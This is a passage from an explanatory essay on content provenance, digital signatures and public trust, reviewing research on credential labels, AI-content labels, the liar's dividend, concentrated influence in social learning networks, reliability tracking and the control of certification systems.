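Apple's Safari had already stopped showing the name, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar later in 2019. The hosts of *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast from the certificate seller Sectigo, found this paradoxical because university research had just shown that sites with these certificates were much less likely to be criminal. The name may have been good evidence, but hardly anyone looked at it. Thompson and colleagues recommend full-page warnings, which people can't overlook. Mail providers go further and reject unauthenticated bulk mail before anyone sees it.

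### Labels on pictures and video

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested what people make of a provenance mark after someone points it out. They showed 595 people in the US and UK nine posts in a simulated Twitter feed, first without Content Credentials and then with them. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they agreed with a claim about what it showed.

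The credentials helped people judge doctored pictures. Each participant saw two deceptive composites, and the credentials showed that somebody had combined several images. Trust in the composites fell by about 0.7 points, and agreement with the false claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9. That is a substantial improvement, but it rests on very few pictures, and the same people rated each one twice.

But a faulty record made people trust genuine news pictures less. Trust in one picture fell by 1.13 points more among participants who saw its record marked "invalid" than among those who saw the record in good order. For another picture, the word "incomplete" lowered trust by 0.48 points. "Invalid" means that somebody has tampered with the record, so some suspicion was reasonable, but a record can be incomplete just because somebody edited the file in software that doesn't support the standard.

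Participants saw no explanation of these terms, much as they would see none on a real platform. One was unsure whether "invalid" meant the picture had failed a check or the check itself had gone wrong. Others asked for green, amber and red marks to show which pictures to trust. The researchers think people confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. An attacker could exploit this confusion to cast suspicion on a real photograph by breaking its credential and reposting it. Arizona's expired election image would probably arouse similar suspicion even without an attacker.

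People can also trust a valid mark more than they should. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, surveyed 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway. Each person saw previews of six news articles, half from a well-trusted outlet such as BBC News and half from a less trusted one such as The Sun. The pictures had either no label beneath them, a Content Credentials logo, a logo with the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described checks and edits.

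The full panel raised trust in the outlet by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.29 for the shorter description and 0.13 for the logo. In the US the logo alone made no difference. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones.

The full panel also raised by 0.77 points participants' ratings of how fair, accurate and unbiased the outlet's pictures were. But a credential contains no information about fairness, and a fully documented photograph can accompany a slanted story. Trust rose even though the researchers had made up some details that the outlets had not published and used placeholder text for the edits, which participants had no way of knowing. Since every picture was genuine, the experiment cannot show whether labels help people tell real pictures from fake ones. An impostor who printed a similar panel under a fabricated picture might have gained just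 as much trust.

More often, platforms use labels to mark what AI has made. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge whether news posts were true. The posts combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw accurate "AI-Generated" labels, and one saw labels with some mistakes.

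Participants treated the AI label on an image as a verdict on the claim, even though a true claim can have an AI illustration and a false one can have a real photograph. With labels, they recognised 84.9% of the false claims with AI images, compared with 82.1% without them. They also became less willing to believe true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with unlabelled photographs. Overall, the labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, equivalent to picking the true claim out of a pair 61% of the time instead of 63%. This change was barely statistically significant.

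AI labels can therefore harm an honest speaker. If a mayor illustrates a real evacuation order with an AI-made map, some residents may take the "AI" label as a sign that the order is false. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made written articles seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed using AI to fit magazine pictures to a layout, and worried that an AI label would make viewers assume the whole post was artificial.

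Labels also affect how people see nearby posts. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which warnings on some items made the rest more credible, even after researchers had explained which items got warnings. Marks of authenticity might instead make unmarked items less credible. The Twitter experiment hints at this kind of comparison, since people trusted intact marks slightly more in feeds that also contained faulty ones. But every post in those feeds had some kind of mark, so the experiment did not test what people infer when a mark is missing.

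### What a missing mark should mean

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what buyers should infer when a seller could prove the quality of a product but stays silent. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, and each can post an unforgeable inspector's certificate in its window for free. If none of them posts it, customers will assume an average score of 3, so the restaurants with 4 and 5 do better by posting theirs. The average of the remaining three is then 2, so the restaurant with 3 posts too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the restaurant with 2 posts as well. Customers can then correctly conclude that a restaurant with no certificate in its window has a score of 1.

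The argument holds only if proof is easy to provide and customers notice the empty window and know that the owner could have filled it. If some restaurants had never been inspected, an empty window would be much weaker evidence that a restaurant was dirty.

Statements here are either genuine or fake, so the reasoning is shorter. If signing is free and listeners have any doubt about unsigned statements, every genuine speaker signs, and only fakes remain unsigned. When only some genuine speakers sign, a missing signature is weaker evidence of a fake. The table follows 10,000 statements, 5% of them fake, and assumes that impostors can't sign.

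| Genuine statements with a signature | Genuine statements without one | Fakes, all without one | Chance that an unsigned statement is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Half | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 99 in 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |

Even when half of all genuine speakers sign, a listener has little reason to doubt an unsigned statement. That reason grows mostly as the last few speakers start signing.

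This also helps explain why adoption can stall. Suppose the burden of signing is a fifth of the benefit of being believed. While nobody signs, listeners already believe genuine statements 95% of the time, so a signature would add only 5 percentage points, too little to justify signing. Signing becomes worthwhile once about 79% of genuine statements carry a signature, because listeners then believe fewer than 80% of the unsigned ones. If a rule pushed enough speakers past that point, signing could then sustain itself. In practice, the pressure on speakers to sign would be lower, since Chrome's users hardly reacted when a mark disappeared.

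Listeners can infer less from a missing signature when fewer signatures reach them. LeeYouk cites a recent audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of the files that researchers uploaded with standard AI provenance signals. If platforms displayed signatures on genuine statements at the same rate, a statement with no visible signature would still be genuine 88% of the time, even if every genuine speaker signed.

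The audit also found that platforms had labelled only 33% of a sample of deepfakes that experts had identified. If platforms never label real footage as "AI", a missing label is 1.5 times as common on real footage as on deepfakes. Its absence should therefore raise the probability that a video is real from 50% to just 60%, so Höltervennhoff's participants would be wrong to find a missing label very reassuring on today's platforms.

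An institution can benefit from signing its statements even if no others do. If a finance ministry announces that it signs everything and does so 999 times in 1,000, an unsigned announcement in its name has only a 2% chance of being genuine, assuming again that 5% of statements in its name are fake. But people would have to know about the policy, and the ministry would have to keep to it, including at night and in emergencies. People could ignore an urgent announcement that the ministry failed to sign, and a few such lapses would teach them to accept unsigned fakes.

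### People who cannot sign

A listener can't use the ministry's signing rate to judge a recording from a shopkeeper who films a riot. Suppose 99% of all genuine statements are signed, but only 10% of genuine bystander recordings are. If 5% of supposed bystander recordings are fake, an unsigned one has a 94% chance of being real. A listener who applied the overall signing rate would put that chance at 16% and dismiss recordings that are nearly all genuine.

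Careful listeners can avoid this mistake, but bystanders who can't sign may still lose credibility when others start signing, because impostors may pose as bystanders. In the earlier example of 10,000 statements, suppose 100 of the 9,500 genuine ones come from such bystanders and all other genuine speakers now sign. Impostors can no longer pass as ministries or newspapers, so all 500 pose as bystanders. Only 100 of the 600 unsigned statements are then genuine, or 17%. If four-fifths of the impostors gave up instead, the figure would still be only 50%.

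Some people could buy a phone or camera that signs what it records. Others live where such devices are too expensive or the authorities shut off the internet. A volunteer may trim a video with free software that leaves its provenance record incomplete, and Feng's results suggest that viewers would trust the video less than they should.

Whistleblowers would expose themselves by signing in their own names. A device signature may be nearly as dangerous if an employer can link the device to its buyer. Whistleblowers can instead ask a newspaper or a human rights group to sign for them, but this helps only those whom such an organisation is willing to hear.

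Young and colleagues warned that people may discredit authentic media because it lacks provenance, and called for public education and research on how to display provenance to reduce that risk. Checking tools could help by showing a missing credential as "no information" instead of as a failed check. That label would be accurate for a bystander's video but too mild for an unsigned announcement attributed to a finance ministry that normally signs, so the tools would need a record of who usually signs.

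### Calling a real recording fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019. They argued that as people learn that software can fabricate recordings, liars can more believably dismiss genuine ones as fake. Public warnings about deepfakes can therefore help liars even while protecting people from fakes.

Politicians dismissed damaging evidence as fake before deepfakes were common. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that some photographs of police violence in Catalonia were fake. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were authentic. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used such cases to design five experiments with a total of 15,287 American adults.

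Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake. The politician either stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more or blamed political opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response.

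When the incident appeared as text, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician, by 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. A fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

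When people watched the video, the excuse usually failed. The appeal to uncertainty had no clear effect in either video experiment. The attack on opponents failed in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, but the second experiment also took place just after an election and drew on a different pool of participants, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

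The results for text are weaker evidence about AI than they might appear, because the politicians were denying a written report, which people could fabricate long before AI. Blaming misinformation worked better than apologising, but the researchers claim only that it worked at least as well as a simple denial, so much of the gain could be the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation. It is also unclear how much people believed the denials. In the experiment with the clearest question, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36%, but the earlier experiments found no consistent change in belief.

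Video may now offer less protection against liars. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) showed 182 people in a German sample, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake.

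Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. The experiment took place in early 2024, when deepfakes were better known than in 2021, and the German participants were less likely to have seen the clips before.

Nobody in the study saw the clip without a response, so the result doesn't cleanly reverse the earlier finding. An apology confirms that the video is real and that the politician did something wrong, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself. The researchers estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference, about a sixth, came from people thinking the clip was fake. Participants may simply have preferred a politician who fought back to one who admitted fault. To settle the matter, someone would need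 to repeat the experiment with a group that sees no response. Listeners have become more doubtful of real speech since 2021, so such a study might well find a larger dividend than Schiff and colleagues did.

If people do keep believing video, that hurts victims of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that someone who truthfully calls a video a deepfake may be no more persuasive than someone who lies about it. A policy that makes the public more receptive to denials helps both truthful people and liars, unless it also gives the public a way to tell them apart.

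An allegation of fakery can also harm a genuine speaker. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed the president of Gabon apparently in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur an attempted coup. A government signature on the video would not have answered the doubters, because they already knew the government had released it. They needed evidence about the president's health from someone outside the government, such as a foreign diplomat who had met him.

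### Recordings the speaker never signed

A mayor's signature confirms what she chooses to publish but, as with the Bass clip, it can't disprove a recording that someone else made. If an aide secretly records her insulting a colleague, the recording won't have her signature, and neither will an impostor's fake of the same insult. The signature is equally likely to be missing in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so its absence should not change a listener's mind about whether the recording is real.

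A dishonest mayor can sign every speech and press release for years, then dismiss a real secret recording of her insulting someone by saying, "I sign everything I say, and this isn't signed." Her record makes an unsigned press release suspicious, since she would have signed a real one, but it has no bearing on a private insult, which she would never have signed. Listeners who don't make this distinction give her a larger liar's dividend than she would have had without signatures. A careful listener would ask whether she would have signed the statement if it were real.

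She can also use the same tactic in public. If she signs prepared speeches but not interviews or answers to hecklers, she can later disown whatever goes badly. A promise to sign all her public remarks would make this harder, as long as somebody kept track of when she didn't.

To clear herself, an honest mayor would need an alibi, such as a trustworthy record of what she was doing when she supposedly made the remark. Chesney and Citron considered whether people at risk might buy a service that keeps a continuous, tamper-proof log of their movements and speech. Such a service would seriously invade the privacy of the user and everyone they met. It would also clear the user only if the log had no gaps, and an undated fake clip could refer to any moment in their life.

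A signature is more useful against a dishonest speaker when someone else applies it. If a city council signs the official recording of its meetings, councillors cannot easily disown what they said there. Google's servers signed John Podesta's emails, whether or not he would have wanted proof. A secretly recorded conversation usually has no such third party, and the phone that recorded it would also sign a recording of a voice clone played nearby.

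## Is it dangerous to rely on a few trusted voices?

A listener who can't tell whether a recording is real can still judge it by who published it, which favours speakers the listener already knows. Suppose 99% of the clips that a national newspaper posts are genuine, compared with 80% of those from unfamiliar accounts. With the clumsy imitators of the earlier example, a clip that sounded right had a 99.9% chance of being genuine if it came from the newspaper and 98.7% if it came from an unfamiliar account. With good voice cloners, the chances are 99% and 81%. An honest newcomer's recordings are as reliable as before, but listeners have lost an easy way to tell that they are genuine.

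Newcomers can sign their work, but a signature made with a new key has no history. They need time to build a record, and an audience that pays attention in the meantime. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly relied more on work histories once software could write a good application.

### A newspaper tests its readers

The best evidence that doubt sends people back to sources they trust comes from an experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave 17,199 of its readers one of two quizzes. One group had to say which pictures in three pairs were made by AI, and the other had to say in which countries some photographs were taken. Readers answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the geography questions.

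The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every outlet in the survey, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet among the roughly 6,000 readers whose behaviour the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, the share still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher among them, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

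Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful newspaper can filter some of them out, so its accuracy drops less than its competitors'. Readers then want it more even though they trust it less. In an extension of the model, the most trustworthy outlets gain market power as misinformation grows and can charge higher prices.

The experiment does not show that the general public is concentrating its trust. Of the readers who took part, 94% already subscribed, and the extra visits came from people who already visited about 11 times a day. Light readers did not change their behaviour. The researchers tracked visits to only one newspaper, so nobody knows whether its readers abandoned other sources or ignored newcomers. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper. In a follow-up survey a year later, with a different sample,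 the quiz had no detectable effect on concern. We can reasonably conclude that doubt can make loyal readers more loyal, but the idea that newcomers lose out as a result is still a conjecture.

### Power over what people believe

Widely trusted sources gain what *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (Archer, Cawston and colleagues, 2020) calls epistemic power. People have this power to the extent that they can influence what others think, believe and know, and can give others such influence or deny it to them. A teacher who explains a theorem influences what the class knows. A teacher who tells the class that one pupil is good at mathematics gives that pupil influence, because classmates will then believe the pupil's answers. A politician who convinces the public that a newspaper is "fake news" takes influence away from it.

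Almost everyone has some epistemic power, and people often deserve what they have. Archer and colleagues worry about credibility excess, which is when someone is thought more credible than they really are. Their evidence that celebrities have it is mixed. After Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 about having surgery because of her high risk of breast cancer, 64% more American women took the genetic test she had taken over the next fifteen days. One study attributed more than a million of Barack Obama's votes in the 2008 primary to Oprah Winfrey's endorsement. But a pooled analysis of many studies found that celebrity endorsements improved people's attitudes to a product without, on average, changing what they intended to do.

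Attention gives people the power to influence what others believe, even if it doesn't make them more credible. In 2016 Robert De Niro urged American television viewers to watch an anti-vaccination film, giving it an audience its makers could not have reached alone.

Archer and colleagues argue that epistemic power threatens the legitimacy of democracies when it is unchecked and its holders lack matching expertise. Some theories of democracy hold that decisions are legitimate when citizens reach them by reasoning together. Others justify democracy by its tendency to make good decisions. Both justifications weaken if what citizens hear and believe depends on who is famous rather than who knows the subject.

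Authentication can widen the gap between a speaker's power and their expertise. Archer and colleagues give the example of an eminent chemist who makes public statements about treating cancer. A verified account would make the chemist's advice more believable without making it better. Similarly, in an experiment by Trattner and colleagues, a provenance panel made news pictures seem fairer.

Two of the four philosophers, Archer and Cawston, later argued in *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism* (2022) that celebrities' epistemic power can help support both the legitimacy and the practice of democratic elitism. On this view, citizens should choose between competing leaders and leave most of the governing to them. The argument makes some sense, since a leader who has to win people over needs to be good at being believed. But Archer and Cawston concede that this power brings risks to which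 elite theories are especially vulnerable. For example, citizens in such a system check their leaders mainly by choosing between them, so a leader who controls what citizens believe about the candidates escapes that check.

### When everybody listens to one person

How much damage a trusted speaker can do depends on how beliefs spread. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies a simple model of how they do. Everyone starts with their own estimate of some number, such as how many homes a flood has damaged. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. In every round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they trust, which can include their own. The weights never change, and nobody corrects for hearing the same information twice through different people.

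Under mild conditions, everyone eventually agrees on a weighted average of the starting estimates:

$$\text{consensus} = s_1p_1 + s_2p_2 + \dots + s_np_n$$

Here each p is a person's starting estimate and each s is that person's influence, with all the influences adding up to 1. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the person, so the same weight adds more influence when it comes from an influential listener.

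Golub and Jackson prove that as a society grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, that person's error stays in the consensus no matter how many others join.

The simplest way for this to go wrong is to have one leader and many followers. Each follower gives the leader's estimate a weight of a and their own the rest. The leader gives the followers' estimates a combined weight of b and keeps the rest for their own. The leader's influence, s, then has to satisfy

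$$s = (1-b)\,s + a\,(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The leader's influence doesn't depend on the number of followers. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, that influence is 0.30. If the leader almost stops listening and b falls to 0.05, the leader's influence rises to 0.86, even though the followers trust the leader no more than before.

Suppose the flood damaged 1,000 homes, the followers' estimates average 1,000, and the leader falsely says 1,100. The group will settle on 1,030 if the leader listens and 1,086 if not. In general, the consensus moves by 30% of the size of the lie in the first case and 86% in the second.

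Those figures assume that the leader lies once and then revises the estimate as everyone else does. A leader who repeats the lie and never revises it has a b of 0 and therefore an influence of 1. The followers give this leader a weight of only 0.3, but the average follower has moved 51% of the way to the lie after two rounds and 92% after seven.

An honest leader's mistakes also stay in the consensus. Suppose the leader and followers are equally accurate. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance (the average squared error) by n. If the leader's influence is 0.30, the leader's error alone contributes 0.30², or 0.09, of one person's variance. A plain average of about 11 independent estimates has the same variance, so the group can never be more accurate than that, even with a million members. If the leader's influence is 0.86, the group is less accurate than a plain average of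 two independent estimates.

Individual caution doesn't necessarily protect the followers. If each follower gives the leader a weight of 1%, and the leader gives the followers 1% between them, the leader's influence is 50%. A person may also be influential with hardly any direct audience. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line and mostly listen to the person in front. If each gives that person 90% of the weight and the one behind 10%, and the person at the front gives their own opinion 90%, that person's influence is 89%, although only one other person listens to them directly. A press officer whom every reporter quotes at second or third hand might be in a similar position.

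Unlike people in the model, real people can stop trusting a source that keeps misleading them. But even rational people can end up using fixed weights when they follow a changing situation, as Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023) show in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*. Equality also seems to help people who act strategically. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* identifies an "egalitarianism" condition under which they learn which of two actions is better.

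### A royal family with bad luck

A few prominent people can mislead a society without anyone lying or making a mistake. In Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1998), people repeatedly choose between an option with a known payoff and one with an unknown payoff. Each person sees their own results, those of the neighbour on each side, and those of a small "royal family" that everyone observes.

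Suppose the options are two medical treatments. The old one works 50% of the time, and the new one works 60% of the time if it is good and 40% if it is bad. The new one is good, and everyone starts out 60% confident of that, so they all try it. If the royal family has five members, there is a 1% chance that the treatment fails for all five in the first round. If that happened, even people who saw it work for themselves and both neighbours would think it only 40% likely to be good. Everyone would return to the old treatment, and they would never discover the mistake because nobody would try the new one again.

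That 1% chance is the same in a village and in a country of a hundred million. Bala and Goyal show that without the royal family, a large enough society would eventually settle on the better option. Some people would have enough early luck with it to persist, and word of their results would spread from neighbour to neighbour. In this example, giving people more information makes them worse off. Better authentication wouldn't help, because every report they received was genuine and true.

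### Forty people and a jar of sweets

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested the effect of a central figure on real people. Participants in groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own, and repeated both steps once. More accurate answers earned more money.

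In 13 decentralised groups, everybody had four connections. In 13 centralised groups, one person, chosen at random, was connected to everybody, and the other 39 could see only that person's answer. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table shows the error of each group's average answer, in standard deviations of the first guesses.

| Group | Error before | Error after |
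|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Decentralised groups improved in 12 of the 13 trials, probably because people with less accurate answers tended to revise them more. Centralised groups could improve much more or get worse, depending on whether the central person's guess was on the helpful side of the group's average, as it was for 30 of the 57 questions. Across all 57, the centralised groups' error fell by about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for the decentralised groups, so relying on one person brought a slightly smaller gain and a much larger risk.

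Choosing the central person by track record would not have helped much, because people who did well on one question were hardly any more likely to do well on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03). The experiment is least like public life in this respect, because its questions covered unrelated subjects, such as calories and hats, while a flood engineer can be expected to know more than most people about each new flood.

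### When a leader deserves the weight

Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible. Golub and Jackson warn against excessive attention to a few pundits, but they make an exception for people whose information dominates everyone else's. We can use their model to work out how much better a person's information has to be to justify deferring to them.

Let V be the variance of the followers' plain average and L the variance of the leader's estimate. If their errors are independent of each other, the consensus has a variance of s²L + (1−s)²V. That is lower than V, so following the leader improves on ignoring them, when

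$$L < V\,\frac{2-s}{s}$$

The table shows how large the leader's typical error (standard deviation) can be, as a percentage of one follower's, before the leader makes the consensus worse.

| Followers | Leader's influence 0.30 | Leader's influence 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with independent errors | 24% | 12% |
| 1 million, with independent errors | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| 1 million, with a tenth of their variance in common | 75% | 37% |

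Large groups of people rarely make independent errors. If they did, the average of a million estimates would be so accurate that practically no leader could improve on it. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* points out that the usual statistical case for the wisdom of crowds assumes that errors are uncorrelated, or cancel out, and that people are right on average. Suppose a tenth of each follower's variance comes from an error they all share, perhaps because they have seen the same misleading video. The average of a million followers' estimates is then no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. A leader who hasn't fallen for the video needs an error only a quarter smaller than a follower's to improve the consensus.

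How dangerous it is to rely on a few voices depends heavily on what everyone else relies on. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* finds that the pattern of people's first estimates helps predict whether a crowd will benefit when influence is concentrated in a few people. A fake that reaches millions of people gives them the same mistaken belief. A careful newspaper then becomes more valuable, but it also does more harm if it falls for the fake, because there are fewer independent opinions to correct it.

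### Why not listen to everyone?

A community in which everyone hears everyone also has problems. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities of scientists using a model based on Bala and Goyal's. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the right theory, because a few unlucky early results couldn't discourage everybody at once.

Experiments with people have had similar results. *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes a competition in which teams of data scientists worked on hard problems. Teams whose members could all see one another's solutions never found the best one, while half of the teams whose members could see only a few colleagues' solutions did. The well-connected teams probably failed because they copied the first decent solution and stopped looking for a better one.

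Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, had people guess one after another which of two possibilities was true. Each had a private clue and could see some of the earlier guesses. When people could see about a quarter of the earlier guesses, the last eight in each group of 40 did 12.6% better than people who saw none. When they could see about three quarters, they did only 5.7% better. People seem to forget that earlier guessers were copying too, so they count the first few opinions many times over. Readers could make the same mistake when a thousand accounts repeat one newspaper's story.

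In an emergency, however, speed can matter more than accuracy. In Golub and Jackson's model, people who give nearly all the weight to their own opinion can reach the truth but may take arbitrarily long, while people who all follow one person agree in a single round. Residents fleeing a fire have no time to compare opinions and need to take routes that don't block one another, so a voice they will follow is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong.

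That is an argument for trusting a fire chief about which road to take this afternoon, but not necessarily about who started the fire or who should be the next mayor.

### Spreading the influence

The most obvious remedy is to have several trusted voices. If five leaders share an influence of 0.30 equally, each has 0.06, and a lie by one moves the consensus by 0.06x. The group's best possible accuracy rises from that of 11 independent people to that of 56.

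This works only if the five are independent. If they all get their facts from one press agency, the agency's mistakes still have an influence of 0.30. Signed provenance could help listeners notice this, for example by showing that five reports used the same recording.

Several trusted voices also make each one's identity less valuable to steal. The hijackers of the SEC's X account moved the price of bitcoin because some traders acted on a single post. But a thief can choose the voice with the weakest security, so listeners get the full benefit only if they wait for a second voice to confirm the message before doing anything drastic.

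Leaders can also reduce their own influence by listening. In the example with one leader, raising b from 0.05 to 0.7 cut the leader's influence from 0.86 to 0.30 without the followers changing anything. Listening can also make leaders more accurate. In Becker's centralised groups, the average error of the people in the middle fell from 0.98 to 0.78 after they saw what the others thought.

A mayor who listens only to three advisers concentrates influence in those three people. Golub and Jackson show that a large society will reach the truth if no small group gets vastly more attention than it gives, and no small group ignores nearly everyone else. But software can now write ten thousand letters from residents who don't exist, so leaders who try to listen more widely need to authenticate the public as well as their advisers.

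Trusted voices can help newcomers gain an audience. In *On the uses and abuses of celebrity epistemic power*, Archer, Alfano and Dennis argue that celebrities have a duty to redirect attention to people who deserve it. A newspaper could similarly check an unknown reporter's work and recommend it to readers, though the reporter would first have to persuade the newspaper to do so.

### Keeping score

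A public track record could let newcomers earn trust without a patron. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes "reliability tracking", in which software collects a public figure's past statements and a language model scores them by comparing factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the person did. A browser could then warn readers about unreliable speakers and show, for example, that someone is reliable on one subject but tends to overpromise on another. Forethought says early prototypes exist and estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

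Such a record could build up fairly quickly. Suppose reliable speakers get 95% of their claims right and unreliable ones get 70%. Each correct claim then multiplies the odds that a speaker is reliable by 95/70, or about 1.36. A speaker who starts with an even chance of being reliable reaches 95% after ten correct claims in a row. A wrong claim multiplies the odds by 5/30, which cancels out about six correct ones.

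Speakers could raise their scores by sticking to safe claims. If reliable speakers get an easy claim right 99% of the time and unreliable ones 98%, it takes about 290 correct claims to reach the same 95% confidence that a speaker is reliable. A tracker that gave easy claims as much credit as hard ones would reward people for making dull claims. Forethought suggests also measuring who says interesting things and who deletes old statements that have aged badly.

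Vague and disputed claims are harder to score. Forethought tentatively suggests averaging over the plausible meanings of a vague claim. It suggests either marking controversial claims as such or letting users choose which sources count as the truth. If users choose the sources, though, two people could see opposite scores for the same politician, and each could take their score as proof that they were right. Forethought also expects unreliable speakers to attack the ratings, sue over them or set up rival trackers. It recommends publishing the scoring method so that others can audit it.

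A tracker also needs a reliable way to verify who made each prediction. Otherwise, speakers could disown their failed predictions, and rivals could attribute fabricated ones to them. The tracker would have to leave out leaked recordings such as the Bass clip, or judge them by other means.

Whoever ran a popular tracker would have great power over what people believe, as would a company whose AI assistant decided which sources to quote. A low score could discredit a speaker in front of millions of people at once. Forethought would let users inspect the evaluations and adjust the method, but most would probably keep the default settings, so whoever chose them would largely decide which newcomers were heard.

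## Who controls the systems that certify speakers?

The owner of a popular reliability tracker could ruin a speaker's credibility without making a public statement. A trusted newspaper mainly influences what people believe by making claims under its own name. Readers can compare those claims with what happened, and the newspaper loses readers if its record is bad enough. A certifier affects how much influence other speakers have by deciding whose statements carry a mark of authenticity. Its mistakes are harder to notice because the public rarely hears from the speakers it turned away.

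A certifier can make a mistake by refusing a genuine speaker or by approving an impostor. Stricter rules usually stop more impostors but also refuse more genuine speakers, so a certifier that wants to exclude inconvenient speakers can claim to be keeping out impostors.

### From the signing key to the screen

Several organisations have to cooperate before a resident sees a valid mark on the mayor's evacuation video. C2PA requires signing software to pass an evaluation by what it calls the Administering Authority before the software can get a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Conforming checking tools have to consult the same list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Anyone can sign a file with software from outside the programme, but conforming tools will not recognise the signer.

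C2PA used to keep an unofficial, internal list, but now any certificate authority that meets its published policy can join, according to C2PA (2025). C2PA still writes the policy, and applicants must sign legal agreements with it. In the programme's first phase, applicants could vouch for their own compliance because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) show independent assessment tentatively planned for the second quarter of 2026. That should catch more careless companies, but the added burden will be easier for Adobe to bear than for a hobbyist.

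On the web, certificate authorities answer to browser makers, who can block their certificates, as they did with eMudhra's. Browser makers have also overruled a government. In 2019 Kazakhstan told people to install a state certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked it. But governments also have power over certificate authorities. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western certificate authorities stopped serving some sanctioned Russian banks. Russia set up its own certificate authority, whose certificates worked in the Russian company Yandex's browser but not in the main Western ones.

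A platform can leave a signature intact without showing it. If checking tools hide low-confidence results from the public, as Young and colleagues suggest, whoever sets the confidence threshold decides which evidence people see.

Governments can also push platforms to certify people. British law requires the largest platforms to offer users identity verification, and to offer adults a way to filter out unverified users. In July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, began consulting on how platforms should comply, and two weeks later Meta announced a free "Facebook Verified" badge. From the little Meta has published, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) conclude in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge* that the company compares a video selfie with another likeness supplied by the user, and consults no independent source. If so, an impostor who generated both likenesses might pass. Meta has stated no limit on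 how many accounts one face can verify.

Babbs and Stewardson think the badge would still arguably satisfy much of Ofcom's draft guidance, which largely measures a scheme against the purpose the platform chose for it. Once people use the filter, a lax definition of "verified" lets impostors through, while a strict one hides people who lack identity papers or have good reason not to show them.

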